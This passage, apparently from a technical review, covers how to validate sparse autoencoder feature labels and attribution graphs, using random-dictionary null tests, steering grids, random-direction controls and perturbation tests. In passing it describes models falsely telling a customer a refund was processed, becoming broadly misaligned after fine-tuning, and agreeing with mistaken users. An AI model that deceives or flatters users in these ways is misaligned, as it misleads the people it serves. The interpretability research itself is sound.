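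The wholly random copy did worse than the original on all six of Chanin's benchmarks. Wholly random encoders did worse in other comparisons too. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) found that a random dictionary with the same width and sparsity was worse than the model's plain activations at matching related items. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses features to help predict the results of clinical trials, random directions also scored below SAE features when researchers named and tested them.

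Random encoders still score higher than one might expect. Chanin's random features scored 0.69 for their labels, and in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, about 30% of frozen-encoder features scored above 0.7. This is probably because similar texts produce similar activations, so a random direction with a high threshold picks out a few clusters of similar texts, which a language model can describe. A label that predicts when a feature is active is therefore weak evidence that training found a direction the model uses.

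### How much a soft-frozen feature can learn

The soft-frozen result is the most worrying of the three because that dictionary does well on both labels and editing. How worrying it is depends on how much the dictionary's directions can learn while staying close to their random starting values.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that soft-frozen features can learn very little. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions and the dictionary has 73,728 features. They calculate that the probability of any random start lying within a cosine of 0.8 of a given concept's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. A soft-frozen feature could therefore almost never line up completely with the concept.

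It could still line up partly. Let r be the random start and t the direction of a concept, both of length 1. In so many dimensions they are almost certainly close to right angles. The feature can then move to

v = 0.8r + 0.6t

which has length 1, a cosine of 0.8 with its start and a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. By comparison, the best of 73,728 purely random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with the concept. A soft-frozen feature can thus push the model along a learned direction more than six times as strongly as the best random one, for the same length of vector. The rest of its push is random and may have little effect on the attribute being tested.

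Under a stricter limit, with a required cosine of 0.95, a feature could reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with the concept. The editing score then fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the variance explained from 0.79 to 0.69, while probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64. Most of each score therefore remained under quite tight limits, but even these features could have learned to match the concept much more closely than a random direction would by chance.

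Ordinary training may not move features very far either. Korznikov and colleagues found that a JumpReLU dictionary explained 82% of the variance after 10% of training, compared with 86% at the end. At that point, most of its decoder directions still had cosines near 0.8 with their random starting directions. This supports their view that SAEs get much of their performance from small adjustments to random directions. It also makes the soft-frozen dictionary more like an early stage of an ordinary one than a placebo.

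### Editing with many features at once

An edit in the RAVEL benchmark can change many features at once, unlike turning down one "deception" feature. To change Paris's country, the researchers train a mask that selects any number of features and copies their values from another city, such as Tokyo. A large set of features can succeed at this even if no single one stands for "country".

Random directions could help an edit succeed because a sum of many can approximate a concept. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the one that best matches a concept has a cosine of only 0.09 with it, but the sum of the best 100 has a cosine of about 0.57. An algorithm that can choose which directions to combine can therefore find a usable approximation of almost any concept in a large random dictionary. Much of the information about the concept is then in that choice, so a successful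 edit doesn't validate the label of any one feature.

This advantage seems limited in practice, as the frozen decoder scored 0.55, far below the trained dictionary's 0.72. Even 0.55 may overstate how well the edits worked, because an edit that does nothing can average up to 0.5 by preserving all the other attributes while failing to change the chosen one. In one of the Llama tests, a frozen-decoder dictionary explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

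On Llama and on layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so the editing benchmark could hardly have separated good dictionaries from bad ones there. The comparison at layer 12 is more informative, and suggests that fixed random directions work less well for editing than trained ones, while slightly trained directions can work about as well as fully trained ones. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared single directions using changes of matched size and found that feature directions damaged unrelated tasks where random directions did not.

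### Ordinary dictionaries for random models

An earlier null test randomised the model instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the models had their trained weights, some had their weights from before training, and some had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

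A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE. It then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones where the feature was active. In many settings, scores for random models were close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each input token. Label scores for that control were near chance, so not every SAE scores well on this test.

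Good labels for a random model may still be correct. A network with random weights still turns the same word into similar activations each time, and an SAE can correctly find a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, and that a random network may preserve or even amplify this sparsity. They found some evidence for each idea in toy models.

An accurate label is therefore not enough to show what a model has learned. A feature may be active whenever the word "refund" appears, and be labeled accurately, without being evidence of what the model learned to do with refunds. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones, and they note earlier results that found a difference. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores did separate trained from random one-layer models, and Karvonen and colleagues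 found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

### Tests that do tell them apart

Heap and colleagues found one difference between trained and random models by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed lower, because many features responded to just one or a few tokens. The measure is crude, since the noise control also had a high spread without any abstract concepts.

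Another test is to retrain the SAE from a different seed and check whether the same features reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also found high label scores for a GPT-2 model with random weights, but its features did not reappear after retraining. In the trained model, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of other runs.

Researchers can also test the computation between layers. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains pairs of dictionaries, one for the input of an MLP and one for its output, so that each output feature depends on few input features. With this training, the dependencies were much sparser in trained models than in random ones. The difference was small with ordinary SAEs, which suggests that their usual training objective captures little of the structure in the computation.

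*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested partly random dictionaries on two image models. Li removed a feature, recorded the change in the model's output, and did the same with the best-matching feature from another SAE. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the original change. Between trained SAEs, 12 to 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. When the other SAE had a frozen random decoder, none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any of the three settings.

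The zero was almost certain in advance. At the layer where the edit takes place, Li gives the relative error as

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' patterns of activation, and r is their relative strength. For any c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − (cρ)². A pair can have an error of 0.25 or less only if cρ is at least 0.87. Random directions in a large space practically never come that close to a learned one.

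The same formula suggests that the test would be useful against a soft-frozen decoder, which Li did not include. If a trained feature points exactly along a concept and its soft-frozen counterpart has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, the error is at least 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The pair would fail at that layer even though both features could score well on labels and help with editing. Li found that errors at the layer predicted the result at the output for nearly all pairs, so this pair would probably fail the output test too.

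### Attribution graphs and joint errors

Korznikov and colleagues didn't test transcoders or attribution graphs, and they don't claim that their numbers apply to them. If a partly random transcoder reconstructed poorly, a graph built from it would at least have larger error nodes. With a soft-frozen dictionary, that increase could be hard to notice. At layer 12 of Gemma, the soft-frozen SAE left 21% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the trained one.

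*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) estimated each feature's causal effect from its activation and the gradient along its decoder direction, much as an attribution graph does. The effect exceeded a fixed threshold for 328 features with a trained dictionary, 225 with a random decoder, and 170 with a shuffled decoder. A random encoder raised the number to 3,040 because nearly every feature became active. This suggests that a graph could contain many apparently influential nodes even if their directions were random.

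None of these experiments measures how often the three tools make the same mistake about one feature. In the study by Korznikov and colleagues, the label score came from randomly chosen features, the probing score from the best feature for each concept, and the editing score from the set of features the mask selected. Even if all the scores came from the same features, their averages would not show how many features pass all three checks. If 70% of features pass each check, between 10% and 70% could pass all three.

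To test this directly, researchers could label each feature in a fully trained dictionary and a soft-frozen one, use the label to write down predictions for the graph and for steering, and count the features that pass all three checks. Suppose 70% of features pass each check in both dictionaries, but 40% of the trained features pass all three, compared with 10% of the soft-frozen ones. Passing all three would then have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the trained dictionary, although the separate scores would show no difference.

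## Does steering confirm what inspection says about a feature?

Steering tests a label more directly than inspecting the dictionary again, because the result depends on the model's own later layers. The dictionary's training doesn't guarantee that turning up a feature labelled "deception" will make the model lie more, and predictions like this often fail.

Steering may be an unreliable check on a feature's label because the label is based on the encoder, while the intervention uses the decoder. Steering can therefore have unexpected effects even when the label is accurate, or effects that seem to fit the label when it is wrong.

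The label also determines which feature the researchers steer and what they look for in the output. Suppose they steer 20 features whose labels mention lying, and each has an independent 5% chance of seeming to work by accident. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### Features that detect and features that write

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures how often the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens it promotes. For each feature, the paper lists the 20 output tokens that the decoder direction promotes most. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The *output score* measures how much probability the listed tokens gain, weighted by rank, when the feature is turned up on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

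In 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, high input and output scores rarely occurred together. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third showed the reverse. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Turning it up to high strength made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than write "primary" itself. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 but made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

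These scores don't measure how many labels are wrong. "Primary" is probably a good label for the layer 8 feature, which seems to pass information about the current word to later layers. A feature that is active just before the word "hair" and promotes it could also have an input score of 0 and a good label. But researchers need to decide whether a label describes what the feature detects or what it makes the model write, because the two kinds of label predict different results from steering.

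Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared two ways of choosing which features to steer. They studied an OpenAI model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. One set contained the 100 features whose activations differed most between this model and an aligned one. The other contained the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution between misaligned and aligned replies to the same prompts. They estimated a feature's attribution as

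−(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

where a is the activation vector, ā its average over many prompts, d the feature's decoder direction, and g the gradient of the loss on the reply. The score is high if the direction is unusually active and also makes the reply more likely.

They then steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the results. Steering with a random feature also shifts the grades somewhat, so their plots show the typical range for random features as a grey band. More of the features chosen by attribution than of those chosen by difference in activation could steer the model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second study, of a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Some of this advantage is built in, because the attribution score is a linear estimate of the effect of changing the activation along the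 same decoder direction. Still, this is good evidence that a difference in activation is a poor guide to which features matter.

One feature ranked first by attribution in both studies. GPT-5 described the texts that activated it most as long political argumentation, but described the steered replies as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. Turning the feature up increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. A researcher who saw only the texts might have labelled it "political argument" and ignored it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature, which is a better name, but they based it partly on the steered replies, so those replies cannot also be used to test it.

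### Interpretability scores and steering scores

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering works better with dictionaries whose features are easier to label. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with the same kind of label score as Korznikov and colleagues, and steering with AxBench. In AxBench, a language model gives steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

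The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative among the two least sparse groups. The correlation fell to about zero when Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token.

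This is weak, indirect support for using label scores to predict steering. Each data point is an average over a whole dictionary, so we cannot tell from the study whether steering with the best-labeled features in a given dictionary has the effects their labels predict.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the side effects of steering. They generated sentences with four known properties (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and trained SAEs on the activations of two models. By the usual correlational measures, most features responded to only one property. They then set features to five times their maximum activation and used probes on the last layer to measure the effect on every property.

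Steering usually moved the intended property, but it also moved others. Mueller and colleagues define *selectivity* as the size of the effect on the target divided by the sum of the effects on all values of the other properties. For ordinary SAEs, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.32. The sum includes seven to nine other values, so at a selectivity of 0.25 each of them moved, on average, about half as much as the target.

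The effect of steering two features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Two features can each disturb a third property and still add up this way, so the result doesn't show that the features are independent. The sentences were artificial and the steering was strong, so the side effects may differ in size on ordinary text. But they show that a feature can look specific to one concept under inspection and still change several when steered. In the refund case, a change in the reply's honesty could come with a change in its tone, and a researcher who measured only honesty would miss the change in tone.

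### The steering grid

Researchers often validate a feature's label by steering that feature at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat this test as one cell of a grid. The columns are different strengths, and the rows are the single feature, a set of features steered together, and random directions that distort the activations by a similar amount.

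They began with a feature in a small Qwen model. It was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because the model's replies that activated it most tended to begin by denying personal thoughts or emotions. If the label describes what the feature does, turning the feature up should not reduce the number of disclaimers. They tried five strengths on eight questions about the model's identity, with 12 replies to each. For comparison, the lower row of the table gives the rate of philosophical vocabulary when they used different prompts to test a feature labelled as being about humans and art.

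| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Self-disclaimer" feature: replies with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| "Humans and art" feature: replies with philosophical words | 0% | 10% | 50% | 99% | 92% |

Disclaimers became rarer with steering in either direction. At +500 the model often replaced them with musings about contemplation and introspection. Two labellers who read the steered replies without knowing the original label both described a contemplative style applied to any topic. So seeing the feature's effects at another strength led to a different label.

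The Qwen result is messy, because only 12 of the 96 replies at +500 were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of vocabulary, compared with 89 at baseline. A similar feature in Gemma gave a cleaner result, because the text stayed as varied as usual when the feature was turned down to −200. This reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61%, as expected from the label, but it also made the model speak as "we" in every reply, compared with 6% before. A researcher who counted only disclaimers would have missed the second change and considered the label confirmed.

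Nobody knows how common such cases are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features by a rule they fixed beforehand and found no further convincing case, but most of the Qwen text was already degenerating at the steering strengths where its style changed. Their labels also came from the model's replies to a small set of prompts, and a larger collection of texts might have produced better labels.

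Steering three Qwen features together also had an effect that their labels would not suggest. The features were labelled philosophy of mind, self-disclaimer and wonder, and their directions were nearly at right angles. Turning any one of them down to −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Turning all three down to −500 sometimes produced a recipe with the usual layout but meaningless codes in place of the ingredients.

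Part of the difference is size, since adding three directions makes a larger change than adding one. The fair comparison is with one feature at −1000, which distorts the activations about as much as the three together. That one feature produced the codes in 1 of 90 replies, compared with 7 of 72 for the three. Random directions of matching size produced them in 6 of 2,400 replies, and five other sets of three features never did, although those sets damaged the text in other ways. But in a Llama model, turning down one feature at matched size did about as much damage as turning down three. The evidence that features can be jointly necessary is therefore good for these three Qwen features but mixed in general.

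If turning down one feature has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because other features may compensate. Researchers who rely on such a test may therefore reject a correct label for the feature.

Automatic checks for broken text can also miss it. Common checks detect very short replies and repeated words, but in some cells of the grid they flagged nothing even though the variety of vocabulary had fallen to about a third of normal. A judge scoring text for contemplative language could count such text as a success.

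### Random directions and equal strength

Steering tests need random directions for comparison, because almost any large change to the activations affects the output. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much steering with random directions can achieve. They built their own steering vector from the average difference in activations between paired texts, rather than using an SAE feature, to make a Qwen model less inclined to agree with users who are wrong. They adjusted the strength of every direction until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

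On average, 320 random directions had 26.5% of the vector's effect, and none had a larger effect. This is good evidence that the direction matters, but it doesn't single out that particular vector, because directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to it had 73% of its effect, and those with a similarity of about 0.7 had 91%.

Random directions in a large space are nearly all at right angles to the vector, so comparing it with them provides little information about nearby directions. A feature that mixes deception and reassurance equally has a cosine of about 0.7 with each. If SAE features followed the same curve, the mixed feature would steer about nine-tenths as well as a pure reassurance direction, and it would easily beat random directions even if it were labelled "deception". The curve comes from one layer and one behaviour, so the exact figures may not carry over.

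Luo and colleagues also tested whether a vector that makes a model correct mistaken users might simply make it contradict everyone. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with the user wrong and one with the user right. They tested a Qwen and a DeepSeek model, each with two automatic scores. Steering helped on all four scores when the user was wrong. It also made the model do worse on three of the four when the user was right, which fits the idea that the vector makes the model disagree.

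One of Qwen's scores was the exception. When three people rated freely written replies instead, DeepSeek passed both halves of the test, but Qwen failed because steering barely helped with mistaken users. So whether steering confirmed the label depended on how the researchers measured the output.

"Equal strength" can also mean several things. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sentences, such as one that should continue with "is" and another with "are". They transferred the activations of a fixed group of features from one sentence to the other and checked whether the model switched its answer. They computed those activations both with the SAE's own encoder and with a direct search for the activations that best reconstruct the vector. Both methods used the same decoder directions, but the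 resulting changes differed in size and direction.

With the encoder's activations, a Llama model switched its answer on 175 of 304 inputs. When the researchers scaled the alternative change to the same total length, it missed 11 of these switches and added one. When they scaled it to the same KL divergence, all 304 decisions matched. On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", however, matching the length at each token position separately gave the closest agreement.

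In a harder test on a larger Gemma model, Zhang and colleagues constructed feature activations that pointed the change in a different direction from the encoder's. These reconstructed the model's activations at least as well as the encoder's did and gave changes of the same length at every position, but they still led to a different decision on 77 of 478 inputs. Matching the KL divergence reduced this to 8, though the matching itself may produce some of the agreement because it uses the model's output on the same input being tested. The researchers also caution that agreement with the encoder's version doesn't show that either version is faithful.

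In the steering grid, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen matched random directions to features by their effect on the length and angle of the activations. The random directions may still have changed the model's output probabilities less than the features did. Matching on the KL divergence between output distributions could have given a smaller difference between features and random directions.

### What successful steering proves

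Steering with SAE features had a poor reputation after AxBench found that simple baselines beat it. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and removed features with low output scores. The table compares their results with the original ones. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights.

| Method | Score at layer 20 | Score at layer 31 |
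|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| SAE features, original result | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE features, repeated without filtering | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The filtered features scored about three times as high as the original result. But much of that gain also appeared when Arad and colleagues repeated the test without the filter. At layer 31, filtering raised the score by only about 21%.

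Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give stronger evidence for labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they looked for a tag that matched the posts that activated it. They then filtered by output score, kept the 50 best matches and steered with those features. On several forums the AxBench scores were close to the LoRA result, though still below prompting. Removing the output score filter made only a modest difference, so labels based on activations alone predicted the effects of steering fairly well.

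This success for inspection probably isn't due to overfitting, because the researchers tuned their method on one layer and seven forums, then also tested it on another layer and four more forums. Better labels seem to be part of the reason, since matching features to tags that people had chosen is stricter than asking a language model to describe a few passages. The earlier failures of SAE steering may therefore be partly due to bad labels and poorly chosen features.

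But the test covered the best matches, not typical features, and most of the labels were topics. A topic such as baseball is easy to recognise both in the texts that activate a feature and in the steered output because it has its own vocabulary, which deception lacks. A high score also doesn't rule out nearby labels, because the judge checks whether the text contains baseball, not whether "sport" would fit the feature better. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) makes the related criticism that the usual ways of selecting features and validating them by steering don't generally separate abstract features from those tied to particular tokens.

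Turning a feature up shows only what it can do. Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish features that could cause a reply from those that did cause it, which must also have been active on the prompt. If the model lies when the "deception" feature is turned up to five times its normal maximum, that is evidence that the feature's direction can cause lying, but much weaker evidence that the feature caused a particular lie, such as one about a refund.

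### A test that could refute a label

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a falsifiable claim about a feature needs predictable effects and clear criteria for success and failure. In the refund case, before steering anything, researchers would write down the prompts, steering strengths, measurements and the result that would make them abandon the label "deception". They would also choose prompts that should give different results depending on whether the feature represents deception or reassurance.

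| Prompt | Prediction for "deception" when the feature is turned down | Prediction for "reassurance" when the feature is turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Worried customer, no refund (the original case) | Fewer false claims | Possibly fewer false claims |
| Worried customer, refund has gone through | Little change | Less comforting, still true |
| Bluffing game with nobody to comfort | Fewer lies | Little change |

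The original prompt is nearly useless for choosing between the labels. Suppose a true deception feature would pass the test on this prompt 70% of the time and a reassurance feature 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2. If a deception feature would also pass on the other two prompts 70% of the time, but a reassurance feature only 5% of the time, the ratio for a pass there is 0.7/0.05, or 14.

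Turning the feature down can have an effect only if it is active on the prompt, so the researchers should check this first. They should also turn it up on neutral prompts.

The comparisons should include random directions, random features from the same dictionary and rival features with labels such as "reassurance" or "apology". *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports the spread of success rates over 32 random selections of features. The number of comparisons limits how strong the evidence can be. If the "deception" feature beats all of n random directions, the smallest possible p-value under Luo and colleagues' method is 1/(n + 1). This is 5% with 19 directions and 1% with 99, before any correction for testing several labels or kinds of comparison.

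Researchers should test every feature and random direction over the same range of strengths, including values that occur in ordinary text. If they pick the best strength for the "deception" feature, they should do the same for the others and then test all of them on new prompts. They should report whether they matched length or KL divergence, and ideally try both. They should also check the sign. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a bug in an experiment on a toy model with known features. The bug pushed a feature the wrong way and gave a measured effect of exactly zero, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the feature does nothing.

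To measure side effects, the researchers would run unrelated tasks at every steering strength and record fluency and vocabulary variety. Graders who don't know the label would separately rate honesty, warmth and willingness to help. If turning down one feature has no effect, the researchers could also turn down its closest relatives and compare the result with turning down other sets of features of the same size.

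The researchers could keep the label "deception" if turning the feature down made the model lie less in the bluffing game than nearly all the comparisons did, and barely changed its truthful message about the refund. If the model bluffed as often as before and the truthful message lost its warmth, they should drop the label, even though turning the feature down had corrected the original reply.

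## Does steering confirm an attribution graph?

In the refund case, the attribution graph adds a proposed causal path to the label "deception". The "deception" feature strengthens a later feature, "say 'processed'", which makes the word "processed" more likely. Steering can test such a path, but researchers would get some of the results they count as confirmation with almost any dictionary.

### The match that error nodes guarantee

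Error nodes make the local replacement model's output match the original model's exactly on the studied prompt, however good or bad the dictionary is. The match is therefore no evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it further away. A test of the graph therefore has to move away from that point.

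*Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a model's weights, kept the cross-layer transcoder from before the edit, and computed graphs for prompts about the edited fact. The *replacement score*, the share of influence from input to output that runs through features only, fell by a median of about 0.3. The *completeness score*, which gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs come mostly from features, fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about neighbouring facts. Because error nodes still guarantee the right answer after such an edit, checking the answer would not have revealed that the dictionary was out of date, and the drop in completeness was only a faint sign of it.

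### Perturbing the original model

Changing a feature inside the local replacement model doesn't test the graph either. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, points out that the result agrees with the graph by definition, because the graph comes from that model. A test has to change the feature in the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues perturb whole groups of related features by multiplying every activation in a group by −1. They use constrained patching, which holds the altered MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers. They keep attention frozen and measure how active the other groups are and how the output changes.

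One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital" lead to features for saying D in the right position, and features for "Analytics" do the same for A. Both paths lead to features for "say DA_". Suppressing the features for either word weakened the features for its initial and for "say DA_", as the graph predicts. In another test, the model had to name Michael Jordan's sport. Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" features or the "sport" features affected the answer much more than it affected the other group, which fits a graph with two parallel paths.

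Some choices in the procedure make a positive result easier to get. A feature's activation is never negative in ordinary use, so multiplying it by −1 goes further than switching the feature off. Ameisen and colleagues say they often need negative values to change the output meaningfully. For example, suppressing "say _A" at the usual strength did little, and they saw an effect only at −5. They suggest this was because the group contained one feature while "say D_" contained six. That explanation is reasonable, but they gave it after seeing the result.

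The layer range is another such choice. A range that ends too early leaves out some of the layers a cross-layer feature writes to, and one that ends too late fixes the outputs of layers that should respond to the steering. Ameisen and colleagues try different end layers and report the one with the largest effect on the output, which is a sensible way to find an effect but exaggerates the typical one.

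### Adding 36 and 59

The best-known of these tests gives Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In the graph, one path computes the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the size of the sum. The paths meet in features for sums ending in 95.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened and the size path stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, which is consistent with the surviving size estimate and a last digit from adding 9 to itself (9 + 9 = 18). By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking "such numerology" with a grain of salt.

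The graph's prediction was only that the last digit would change and the tens digit would not, and this was right both times. The idea that the remaining digit gets added to itself was right only once. If every wrong last digit were equally likely, the chance of getting at least one of two guesses right by luck would be 1 − (8/9)², or about 21%. The answer 98 is therefore good evidence for separate paths but weak evidence for any particular explanation of the 8.

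The example also shows that a path can be correct even when a feature on it is mislabeled. Ameisen and colleagues at first relied on text examples alone and mistook a feature for "6 + 9" for one that represents any sum ending in 5. On 36+59, suppressing the feature should disturb the final 5 under either label, so the perturbation test couldn't have corrected the mistake. A problem such as 37+58 distinguishes the two labels, because only a feature for sums ending in 5 should be active there. The researchers found the right label by plotting each feature's activity over all 10,000 addition problems with numbers up to 99.

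### Where researchers read the result

In the addition test, the researchers ran the dictionary's encoder on the altered activations and found that the last-digit path had weakened. This is a *dictionary readout*. They also read the answer, 98, from the model's output, which is an *output readout*. The two readouts differ in how easily they could have contradicted the graph.

In the refund example, with its toy numbers, turning the "deception" feature off must lower the pre-activation of "say 'processed'" by 1.5. Suppose that, according to the graph, each unit of "say 'processed'" adds 2 to the logit of "processed", so the logit should fall by 3. If the real MLP hardly responds to the direction that this feature detects, the logit might fall by only 0.2. The pre-activation computed by the encoder still drops by the full 1.5, so the dictionary readout agrees with the graph and the error is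 visible only in the output.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that steering with attention frozen is "nearly forced" to confirm a direct effect of one feature on another, and is certain to do so if the range of altered layers ends where the target feature takes its input. Only effects beyond the target feature can test the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested more systematically whether graphs are mechanistically faithful, meaning that the model uses the mechanisms they show. On 20 prompts, they disabled each feature in turn and compared its effect on each later feature with the influence the graph assigns to that pair. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.72. This is fairly high, but they used the encoder to measure the effects, and the direct effects are nearly guaranteed to match the graph. They also compared absolute values, so the test could not detect an effect with the wrong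 sign. In a companion test, they measured the change in the model's output probabilities instead. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

A stricter test compared how activations in the local replacement model and the original model responded to the same change. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 even if its length is ideal, so nearly all the error at that layer was in the direction of the response. The discrepancies compounded over more layers. The direction got worse gradually, while the size could become very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect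 that the frozen rescaling of activations causes the errors in size.

Although the two models diverge in this way, the case studies went well, probably in part because their tests were much less demanding. They perturb several features at once, pick the most effective layers and check whether a few large effects go in the right direction. Ameisen and colleagues call this degree of validation very coarse, and say that ideally a graph would predict the effect of perturbing any feature at any layer on any other feature.

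The table sorts the readouts by how far they depend on the dictionary.

| Readout | Part of the dictionary it passes through | Can it contradict the graph? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer of the local replacement model on the studied prompt | All of it, with error nodes making up the difference | No |
| Effect of a change inside the local replacement model | All of it | No |
| Pre-activation of the next feature in the original model, attention frozen | Encoder of that feature | Hardly |
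| Activation of a feature several steps later | Encoder and selection rule | Yes |
| Activations of the original model, compared with the local replacement model's | None | Yes |
| Original model's output | None | Yes |

In every row, the dictionary still supplies the direction of the change. The readout determines only whether it also supplies the measurement.

### Tests read from the output

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran a large set of tests judged by the model's output. Their program grouped the features in graphs for Gemma-2-2B by how they responded to a few related prompts, and named each group after a concept such as "Texas". To test the groups, they suppressed the features for one state, city or capital, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model now named the other capital. They left attention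 free to respond to these changes, because freezing it forces some direct effects.

This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. Using the same number of random features from the same layers worked for 0.7%. In three other subject areas, the success rate ranged from 19% for painters to 78% for books, compared with at most 8% for random features. The labelled groups had some advantage because the researchers counted the best of seven combinations of groups but only the best of three random sets, but this can't explain the gap for states.

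The most informative comparison swapped the features with the greatest influence in the graph, regardless of their labels. This succeeded for only 4.2% of pairs of states. In a smaller test with Dallas as the target, swapping these features redirected at most 6 of 49 answers, while swapping the labelled groups redirected 40, even though the labelled groups had less total influence. The most influential features are probably those that any question about a capital needs, so swapping them between two such questions changes little. The labels were therefore a much better guide than influence scores to which features carry the specific answer.

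These swaps confirm a graph's nodes much better than they confirm the path between them. Amplifying the "Austin" features should make the model say "Austin" whether or not it first works out that Dallas is in Texas, so testing the path requires blocking it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports a test of this kind on Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an" if it is going to say "accountant". The graphs contain an "accountant" feature that acts through other features for saying "a" or "an". Disabling such planning features made "an" less likely in cases the model had gotten right. In cases it had gotten wrong, raising them to five times their usual activation made "an" more likely, while raising random features did not have this effect.

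The "accountant" direction might overlap with the output direction for "an", in which case the intermediate features would be irrelevant. To check, the researchers repeated the changes with all other features frozen, so that only this direct effect remained. Disabling the planning features then did less harm, and boosting them hurt about as often as it helped. This is good evidence that the effect on the output passes through intermediate steps. But freezing every other feature blocks all the indirect routes at once, so the test doesn't show that the effect takes the particular route the researchers drew.

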